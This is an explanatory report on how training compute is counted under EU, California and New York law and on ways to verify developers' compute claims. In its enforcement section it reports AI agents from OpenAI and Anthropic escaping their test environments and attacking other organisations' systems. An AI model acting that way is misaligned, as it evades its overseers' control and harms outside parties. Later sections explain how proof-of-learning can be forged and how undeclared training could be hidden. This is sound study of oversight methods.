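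The training compute of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the October 2026 successor to Kimi K3, is harder to estimate. The model page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", which an analyst can't convert into FLOP. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the announcement is a launch post and not a technical report. In *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI promised details of K3's training in a separate report.

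The token count could determine whether K3's training compute exceeds the EU threshold. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters for each token as K2, about 3 per cent, it has around 90 billion active parameters. The model's configuration file would replace that guess with an exact count. Pretraining would take 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP on K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, or 1.9 × 10^25 on the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. It would reach the EU threshold at about 19 trillion tokens.

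Benchmark scores wouldn't help much in estimating K3.1 Pro's training compute. On one of Moonshot's own coding benchmarks, K3.1 Pro scores 61.2 per cent and K3 scores 55.95 per cent. Both come from the same pretraining, so a curve fitted to pretraining compute would give two different estimates for the same pretraining run. K3.1 Pro used more compute in total, but how much more depends on the reinforcement learning, whose returns follow a different curve. Under Epoch AI's rules, that extra compute would probably go in a separate column for fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists ten publications from 4 November to 3 December 2026, the month after the weights were due, and none is a compute estimate for K3.1 Pro.

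Other developers disclosed more in the same months. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens, and says the same text would come to more than 15 trillion in any of the other tokenizers it compared. The compute estimate should use 12.5 trillion, because compute depends on the number of tokens the model itself processes. Using 15 trillion would overstate it by a fifth. About 70 per cent of the training corpus comes from datasets that Nvidia has published, so outsiders could count much of the unique text. They couldn't derive D from that count, because the developer changed the mixture of sources continuously during the run.

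The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of models released in October, gives the number of steps, the batch size and the sequence length. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the first phase of pretraining had 3,000,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, or 6.3 trillion tokens. The second had 500,000 steps of 2,048 sequences of the same length, or 4.2 trillion tokens, bringing the total to 10.5 trillion. With 8.59 billion parameters, 6ND gives 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The companion mixture-of-experts model processed the same 10.5 trillion tokens with 3.83 billion active parameters, which gives 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

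Disclosures like these also keep the benchmark method usable, because each one adds a recent model with known compute to the curves. But each of the two LLM-jp-4 models took less than a fifth as much compute as pretraining Beam or Kimi K2, so curves fitted to them would have to be extrapolated a long way to reach the largest releases.

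## What do laws count, and what follows when the figure cannot be checked?

Laws that use training compute tie duties to a single threshold, so an error of the size that outside analysts usually make can change a model's legal status. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes such capabilities in any model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has that figure.

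A lower threshold helps determine which models are general-purpose. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

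### What crossing the threshold changes

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

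Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, but only below the threshold. They don't have to keep the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, charge nothing for it, and choose a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users doesn't qualify.

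Technical documentation must include training compute, but the exemption means that a provider of open weights who estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to keep the document where an official would look for that estimate. The Commission still expects providers to record the assumptions behind their estimates, and it can ask for them.

A provider should estimate the model's total training compute before the main pretraining run begins, because it has to plan and reserve the chips by then. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits and describe how the provider estimated it. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model, including after release. The Commission treats later work by the same provider as part of the same model, so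 further post-training can push a published model over the threshold.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proving that the model falls short of the most advanced models, for example with benchmark results or forecasts from scaling laws. Safety measures don't help its case, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case, and end only if it accepts the arguments. The presumption is likely to be harder to rebut the further the model's compute is above the threshold, since the Commission takes the size of the excess into account.

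A model below 10^25 FLOP avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still designate it and so subject it to the duties. The criteria for designation include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and compute. They are set out in the Act's Annex XIII, which is reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

### Which compute counts

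The guidelines use two definitions of training compute. The 10^23 threshold covers only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. The 10^25 threshold covers cumulative compute, in which providers should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. An annex lists examples.

| Work | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
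| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merged or reused | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and similar helpers | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
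| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The annex counts every operation the same in any number format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic makes training faster without lowering the total. It gives the formula 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters, but only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, the annex's general method counts the operations actually performed, so the result depends on the active parameters.

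#### Distilled models

Readers of the guidelines disagree about distillation. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) tells companies that they must take into account the compute used to create the original model when they distil or quantise it. This fits the annex for quantised versions, because they reuse the original's weights, but conflicts with it for distilled versions, because the annex explicitly excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

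When a student model starts from another model's weights, the compute used to train those weights should count toward the student's total. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 1B, so the total should include the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the 8B model. It should not include the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the 70-billion-parameter teacher, because that model supplied only probabilities.

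The exclusion covers training the teacher and doesn't mention running it. If the teacher generates text that stays private, the annex counts the compute used to generate it under synthetic data. If the teacher only calculates probabilities for existing text, as Gemma 3's did, the annex has no specific entry, but the general rule points towards counting that compute. If Gemma 3's teacher had 400 billion active parameters, counting the compute used to run it would by itself put the largest Gemma 3 model above the threshold.

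Another passage in the guidelines gives DLA Piper's reading some support. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats whatever a provider does after the main pretraining run as development of the same model. If a company distils its own systemic-risk model, the Commission might therefore regard the student as a version of the teacher, with the same duties, even though the student's total doesn't include the teacher's training. The guidelines don't resolve this. But the annex is clear about what to add up, and DLA Piper's summary is wrong on that point.

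#### Rollouts

The annex doesn't mention rollouts from reinforcement learning, but they most likely count. Rollouts are text that a model generates for training, and developers rarely publish them, so they resemble private synthetic data. If so, discarded rollouts count too. In the annex's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count because the developer needed them to find the 10.

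It is less certain whether the compute used to score answers counts. The annex excludes training a reward model but doesn't address running one over millions of answers. The exclusion for evaluations covers "purely diagnostic" work, and a score that determines the next update doesn't fit that description.

If the developer trains on only a tenth of the rollouts, generating them takes 77 per cent of the compute for reinforcement learning, so leaving them out would lower the total considerably.

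The rules can count only part of a stage of work. The specialist models that generated answers for DeepSeek-V3.2's training data seem to be teachers, so the compute used to train them would not count toward V3.2's total. The compute used to generate the answers would count if DeepSeek kept the answers private.

#### The 30 per cent margin

Providers may choose their own method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A provider who reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, and one who reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have used as little as 9.8 × 10^24. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

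The 30 per cent margin is still far more precise than most outsiders can manage, since even Epoch AI's most confident label allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction. Outsiders could show that a provider's figure was wrong by a factor of ten, but not that it fell outside the 30 per cent margin.

### One set of weights on both sides of the line

A model with 37 billion active parameters, the same as DeepSeek-V3, takes 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token to train. Its training reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 45 trillion tokens, three times what DeepSeek used. Training such a model on 36 trillion tokens takes 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP by 6ND, which is 20% below the threshold if no other compute counts.

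Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generated 1 trillion of those tokens. The legal total then depends on whether the developer published the synthetic text and how much of it they discarded.

| How the developer obtained the 1 trillion synthetic tokens | Generation that counts (FLOP) | Legal total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is publicly accessible | 0 | 8.0 × 10^24 | No |
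| Private, kept every token | 8.0 × 10^23 | 8.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Private, kept one token in three | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Private, kept one token in ten | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The training text is identical in all four cases, so the same training program would produce the same weights. Nobody could tell from those weights which row applies, even with a perfect method for recovering the token count. In the third row, a developer who overlooked the compute used for generation would report 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and still be within about 30 per cent of the true total.

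The rule in the first row also creates an odd incentive. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That reason makes sense for text a developer finds on the web, but the exclusion as written also covers text the developer generates and publishes itself. A developer could therefore lower its legal total by 8 × 10^23 FLOP or more by releasing a dataset. The release might be good for openness, but it would not change what the model can do.

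Some companies object to counting synthetic data at all. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the Commission to drop the requirement, arguing that compute spent on generation has no direct connection to the data that ends up in the final training mixture. Developers do discard much of what they generate, but that is a weak reason to ignore the compute, because the work is often worthwhile precisely because they select the best tenth of a dataset. The stronger, practical objection is that teams may generate data months before anyone decides to use it, and a developer that kept no records at the time can't reconstruct the total later.

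### Modifying a model whose compute is unknown

Companies that fine-tune someone else's model usually don't take on the duties of a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they do only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original model, which it describes as rare. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, used far less than that.

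To apply this rule, a company needs to know the original model's training compute, which it may not know for a weights-only release. If it can't find or estimate that figure, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. The table shows the difference for two models whose compute is known.

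| Original model | Limit on further training, compute known | Limit, compute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 trillion tokens | 0.7 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.2 trillion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |

When the original model's training compute is unknown, the substitute is a third of the lowest compute that would normally put that model in its class. This nearly always makes the rule stricter, so whoever builds on the model is at a disadvantage if the original developer doesn't disclose the figure.

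The substitute works badly when a model's training compute might be above or below 10^25 FLOP, because the company has to know which class the original model is in. Kimi K3 may be one such model. If it has about 90 billion active parameters, the lower limit corresponds to roughly 62 billion tokens of further training and the upper limit to 6.2 trillion. It is also unclear how accurate an estimate has to be before the company must use it. An analyst who knows only that an 8-billion-parameter model probably saw between 1 and 36 trillion tokens has an estimate, but its range is far wider than the 30 per cent margin.

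A company that crosses the limit has to document only its own modification and the data it used, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

DLA Piper has seen fine-tuning materially change a model's capabilities with modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, and the one-third rule is only an indication of that. A small modification could therefore still make a company a provider, even if the original compute were known.

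### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law's strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

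The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered any model distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the law in force may differ from the June wording.

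| | EU AI Act, with guidelines | California, SB 53 | New York, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Later training by the developer | Counts | Counts | Not specified |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Not specified | Not specified |
| Distilled models | Teacher's training excluded | Not specified | Separate test, above $5 million |
| Money | No test | Revenue, for the heaviest duties | Cost of compute |

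The June 2025 bill dealt with distillation more directly than the EU does. A student model's status depended on whether its teacher was a frontier model and what the distillation cost, so nobody had to decide how much of the teacher's training to attribute to the student. But an outsider with only the student's weights would still struggle to determine either one.

Most current open-weight models are easy to classify under the higher American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model with 37 billion active parameters would need 450 trillion training tokens to reach it, and one with 90 billion would need 185 trillion. The highest disclosed count among the models compared earlier is 38 trillion. Many open-weight models would remain below the threshold even with generous allowances for reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

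More models fall near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a recent model trained on 10 to 40 trillion tokens, its pretraining reaches that threshold at somewhere between 42 and 167 billion active parameters. A model above that range is very likely over the threshold, while for a model within it, the parameter count alone isn't enough to tell. A model below the range probably doesn't reach the threshold through pretraining alone, but private synthetic data or reinforcement learning could still push it over.

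### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving incorrect or misleading answers.

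*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit responsible at 36 people, a small staff for that work. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, regulators plan to hold technical discussions with companies first and use formal powers if those fail.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria. The requests therefore depend partly on how companies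 classify their own models.

The best-known cases so far are about safety incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both had AI agents that escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Commission asked both companies about every such breach and what they have changed since, and that its panel of independent scientists contributed questions. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. These cases test whether the Commission is willing to use its powers, but they don't show how it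 would handle a disputed compute figure.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, such as those about compute use.

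The power to demand documents partly solves this problem. An official with the training logs could check the number of tokens, the chip-hours and the volume of generated data, none of which an outsider can get from the weights. But the official first has to suspect that a declaration is wrong, and the public evidence may give no reason for suspicion if the model is in the uncertain range. Logs can also be incomplete. A provider can leave out a run that nobody else knows about, and the threat of a fine is less likely to deter this because the omission is unlikely to be discovered.

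#### The review that left the threshold alone

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold as technology develops. In February 2026 it made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year, according to an internal note cited in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July, six days before enforcement began.

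The case for raising the threshold is that more and more models exceed it. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to its drafters' statement in *AI Act Documents*. The largest training runs probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. A model at 10^25 FLOP may therefore have had a tenth of the leading models' training compute, so it is doubtful that it belongs in a class the Act defines by the most advanced capabilities.

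A provider in that position can contest the presumption, but each case takes time from a unit of 36 people. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove many of these cases. The presumption would also no longer cover Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Poor proxy or unverifiable number?

Critics of compute thresholds object that compute is a poor guide to risk and that nobody outside the company can check the figure. These objections are often run together, but either could be true without the other. Compute might still be a bad measure of danger even if every chip kept a tamper-proof record and regulators knew the total exactly. And if compute predicted danger perfectly, companies would have even more reason to declare a false figure.

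Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She concludes that current thresholds are short-sighted and will probably fail to reduce risk.

Evidence from training efficiency supports much of this. If the gains that Patel and Han measured in small models hold for large ones, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to train takes about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later. A fixed threshold would then miss new models as capable as those it was meant to catch, while still catching models well behind the current leaders. Distillation can lead it to miss more, because a student model can gain from a teacher's training that the EU's total leaves out. Even within a single company,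 the model trained with more compute can be the less capable one, as the final runs of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 suggest.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and defend it only as a first filter, which selects models for notification and closer examination. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what the provider has to do. Some errors in the filter are acceptable if the next stage corrects them. Compute also has the advantage over capability tests that a developer can calculate it before training starts.

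The EU's system only partly follows this design. A provider can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, so later evidence can correct the filter's errors in both directions. But the extra duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, before the Commission has examined anything. The exact number therefore matters more than it would in a pure filter, and a provider near the threshold has a reason to choose the lowest defensible estimate.

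Heim and Koessler also favour compute because external parties can verify it. That is reasonable for a regulator with access to a data centre's records or to the cloud company that rented out the chips. It doesn't hold for someone with only the released weights, except for models so small or so large that any plausible token count puts them on the same side of the legal threshold.

The two objections call for different remedies. Hooker's objection supports updating the threshold regularly or combining compute with other measures, but neither change would make a provider's figure easier to check. Better records would make the figure easier to check, but 10^25 FLOP would be no better as a measure of risk. For a weights-only release, testing capabilities directly avoids some of both problems, because anyone with enough chips can run the tests and interpret the results without a compute figure.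 However, those tests come after the model is public, and a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

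## What would make a compute claim checkable?

A developer may overstate training compute to show that it trained a model itself instead of copying someone else's, or understate it to stay below a legal threshold. Evidence that a training run took place sets a lower bound on compute, which can be used to detect overstatement. A regulator enforcing a threshold needs an upper bound, which requires evidence that the developer left nothing out. That is much harder to provide, because the records can be consistent even if a run is missing from them.

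The possible remedies range from publishing a few more figures, which costs a developer almost nothing, to security hardware that nobody has yet built.

### Publishing more figures

Most of what an outsider lacks would fit in a short table on the model card.

| Useful minimum disclosure | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Tokens processed and unique tokens, for each stage | Calculating 6ND with repeats included |
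| Steps, batch size and context length, for each stage | A second calculation of the token count, and the cost of attention |
| Chip type, number format and chip-hours, for each stage | A physical limit on the number of operations |
| Learning-rate schedule and weight decay | Comparing the number of steps with the decay of unused embedding rows |
| Tokens generated for training, including discarded ones, and the size of the model that generated them | Counting synthetic data and reinforcement learning |

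Several of these figures describe the same quantity, so an outsider can compare them. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) lists four stages of 6.3, 4.2, 0.8 and 0.4 trillion tokens before post-training. These add up to 11.7 trillion, consistent with the stated total of about 12 trillion. The published steps and batch sizes also give the same token counts for the first two stages.

Chip-hours are a looser check. The 1.46 million H100 hours on the Llama 3.1 8B model card could cover at most about 108 trillion tokens in 16-bit arithmetic, so a claim of 150 trillion would have to be false. But the stated 15 trillion implies a utilisation of 14 per cent, and a true count of 45 trillion would imply 42 per cent, which is just as believable.

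| False claim | What a comparison of the figures would reveal |
|---|---|
| Half the true token count, with everything else correct | Steps times batch size gives twice the stated count |
| Half the true token count and half the true batch size | Utilisation looks half as high, which may still be plausible |
| Half the true tokens, steps and chip-hours | Nothing, because the ratios between them are unchanged |
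| A whole stage, or private synthetic data, left out | Nothing |

Measuring how far unused embedding rows have decayed could expose the third claim. This method recovered OLMoE's step count to within about 2 per cent, but it works only if the model has such rows and the developer reports the learning rate and weight decay truthfully.

Published figures therefore give an upper bound on training compute only to readers who trust that the reported chip-hours are complete. They still help with enforcement because they commit the developer to specific numbers, which the European Commission can check against documents it has the power to demand.

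### Publishing the data, code and snapshots

A fully open release lets outsiders repeat parts of the training. OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 include snapshots from different points in training. The LLM-jp project uses only data, software and helper models that others can obtain or rebuild.

That rule led LLM-jp to recreate a filter for educational web pages, because the original relied on a Llama model with a restrictive licence. The new filter processed 24.5 billion documents in about a day and a half on 128 H200 chips. At the chips' full 16-bit speed, that is at most 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, under 3 per cent of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter model. Outsiders can add this work to the total because LLM-jp published the hardware and running time, whereas DatologyAI's compute figure excludes filtering.

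Anyone with the data, code and enough chips can load one snapshot, train it on the text that came next and compare the result with the following snapshot. Small differences in how chips round numbers usually prevent an exact match, so the comparison needs some tolerance. Repeating the whole training run is rarely practical. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that did this routinely would need as much compute as all the developers combined.

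If every stretch reproduced, from random starting weights to the released ones, the declared training would be enough to explain the model. That would set both an upper and a lower bound on the compute spent updating its parameters. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer about any stretch they didn't rerun and about work outside the sequence, such as generating synthetic text or training a teacher model.

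### Proof-of-learning and how to forge it

Most developers won't publish their data, but some might show it to a verifier. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for this. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data and settings used between saves. The verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals and measures the distance between the recomputed weights and the saved ones.

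The verifier accepts the proof if the distance is below a threshold. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that the threshold must be larger than the error from hardware noise but far smaller than the distance between separate training runs.

Proof-of-learning is meant to show only that the developer used at least roughly as much compute as honest training takes. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed how to forge such a proof. According to *SEDULity* (2025), a blockchain paper that builds on this work, the forgery takes significantly less compute than honest training.

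Choi and colleagues describe two ways to fake a training run for a stolen model. The forger can choose starting weights that are already close to the stolen ones and claim they are random. The forger can also alter the training examples slightly, so that each update moves the weights in a chosen direction. The forger actually runs these training steps, so a verifier who repeats them gets the same results.

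The distance test is also weak because it reduces billions of parameters to a single number, so several different sets of weights could pass, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes. Three years after the original proposal, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) concluded that developers still had no way to prove how much compute they had used.

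### Looking for undeclared training data

Proof-of-learning protects against developers who use less compute than they claim. A developer hiding extra training has used more than it claims, so detecting this requires a stricter test. Choi and colleagues propose proof-of-training-data, which is meant to resist any false account of the data that a developer could feasibly construct. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and a series of model snapshots, and the verifier has three main tools for checking them.

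To prevent the known forgeries, the developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. A hash is a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. Altering a single example would therefore change both the starting weights and the data order, which makes it impractical to design examples that push the weights towards a target.

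Another test takes less compute and relies on memorisation. A model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. The verifier checks for this pattern on about 1 per cent of the data in each segment between snapshots. Fabricated snapshots lack the pattern, and so do segments in which the developer skipped much of the declared data.

The verifier can also retrain suspicious segments. It divides the distance between the recomputed and saved weights by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. A large ratio suggests that the declared data doesn't explain the change.

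The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, with 18 segments. Choi and colleagues also tested the memorisation pattern on Pythia models, whose developer publishes the exact order of the training data. The new tests used about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining.

The tests that need little compute are best at detecting overstatement. If a developer adds undeclared text, the memorisation test misses it because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Retraining did detect such additions, including one that came from a different source and made up only 5 per cent of a segment.

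But the verifier has to choose the right segments. Retraining three of 18 equal segments, chosen at random, takes 17 per cent of the original compute. The sample has a 90 per cent chance of including an altered segment if the developer added data to half of them, but only 17 per cent if the developer added data to one. An unusually large change in the weights can point to an altered segment, but the developer can hide this by also skipping some of the declared data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not detect a modest addition to a few segments.

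The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model generates its own training data during the run and the developer can't fix its order in advance. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the training, and must keep the developer's data and weights secret.

### Recording every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the checking into the training run. At every step, the software adds a signed record to a chain. Each record contains a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. The software also replays about 1 per cent of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the declared training program produces the recorded change.

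Each record has to start from the final weights of the previous one, so a developer can't insert extra updates without breaking the chain or falsifying some steps. If the software replays each step with 1 per cent probability, it has a 39 per cent chance of catching at least one of 50 falsified steps and a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of 500. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system reliably detected added data that the memorisation test missed.

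It increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent for a 2-billion-parameter model, the largest tested. That would add little to a research group's costs but a lot to the cost of a company's $100 million training run.

A complete chain gives the number of steps and tokens, which put an upper bound on the compute spent updating the model since the chain began. The verifier needs to know that the starting weights were random, because otherwise the developer could have trained for a month before starting the record. The fast version also depends on a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate this program, which may be too optimistic for a large company with a strong reason to cheat.

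#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust that program. With one, a developer could prove mathematically that it performed a computation correctly while keeping its data and weights secret.

Not all such proofs help verify compute claims. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every update from proofs that a finished model reaches a claimed score on an auditor's test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses the second kind, which takes less computation because the work doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a model trained on 1 trillion tokens from one that needed 30 trillion to reach the same score.

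Proving every update is extremely slow with current methods. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites a system that took about 250 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a million steps one after another would take about eight years.

They propose proving only a random sample. Before training, the developer publishes hashes that commit it to an architecture, a dataset, starting weights and a limit on total FLOP. During the run, the chips hash intermediate results at every step, and separate devices hash the traffic between machines. An auditor then chooses steps for the developer to prove. Each proof includes a running total:

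total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t

The proof fails if the total exceeds the limit. This sets an upper bound on the run, provided the developer can't disguise its size. If the model is larger than declared, its weights or intermediate results won't match the commitments. Extra steps would appear in the network traffic. If the developer trains on α times the declared data, the chance of catching it with Q random checks is

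1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks would have a 99 per cent chance of catching a doubling of the data, while a 10 per cent excess would take 49 checks to catch with the same probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that auditing only the compute of a $100 million run would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The changes to training would add another 2 to 10 per cent, mostly from making the chips' results exactly repeatable.

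Nobody has built this system. The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with even a million parameters. The paper estimates that a usable prototype would take about three years. The design covers only pretraining of dense models, so it would not yet work for DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b or Beam, or for any model's reinforcement learning.

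### Chips that sign receipts

AI chips could also count the operations they perform. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that signed measurements from these chips could support laws with compute thresholds, such as the EU AI Act. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sketches how these measurements could cover a whole training run.

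In their design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds each AI chip and a small security processor. The processor attaches a signed receipt to every intermediate result, such as a set of gradients or a portion of the weights, recording how much computation went into it. The next chip adds its own work and passes the receipt on. Following the receipts back to the random starting weights gives the total FLOP used to produce the finished model. The developer could then reveal only that the total is below a limit.

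The receipts have to record where the work came from, because results split and merge constantly. Suppose a set of weights took 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and two chips each do another 1 × 10^20 FLOP on a copy before combining their results. Adding the two copies' totals would give 12 × 10^20 FLOP, but the true figure is 7 × 10^20, because the sum counts the original 5 × 10^20 twice. The receipts would also need to identify work repeated to save memory, because the EU's count excludes it.

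Such receipts could cover mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, since they count the operations the chips perform. Their main gap is data from outside the system. If a developer generates text on ordinary chips and loads it as training data, no receipt covers the compute used to generate it. Petrie and colleagues regard this kind of smuggling as an open but probably solvable problem. The gap matters for the AI Act, which counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data towards its threshold.

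Much of the hardware is also missing. Some existing chips can attest to their own security settings, but the full design needs a trusted security processor, a stronger enclosure and software that tracks results across thousands of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that encrypting the fast links between H100s would take about 3 per cent of their computing power. It also concludes that governments can probably break into the best enclosures available today. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years.

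A developer might also mix ordinary chips into a cluster of receipt-signing ones and let the two kinds exchange data without logging it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that each compliant chip check other chips' certificates before working with those chips.

### Proving that nothing was left out

Receipts could give an upper bound on the work recorded for one model, but a regulator may also need to know whether the developer secretly trained another. Petrie and colleagues describe compute accounting for this purpose, in which a developer accounts for all its chips' time, including idle time, and shows that the total matches the capacity of its data centres.

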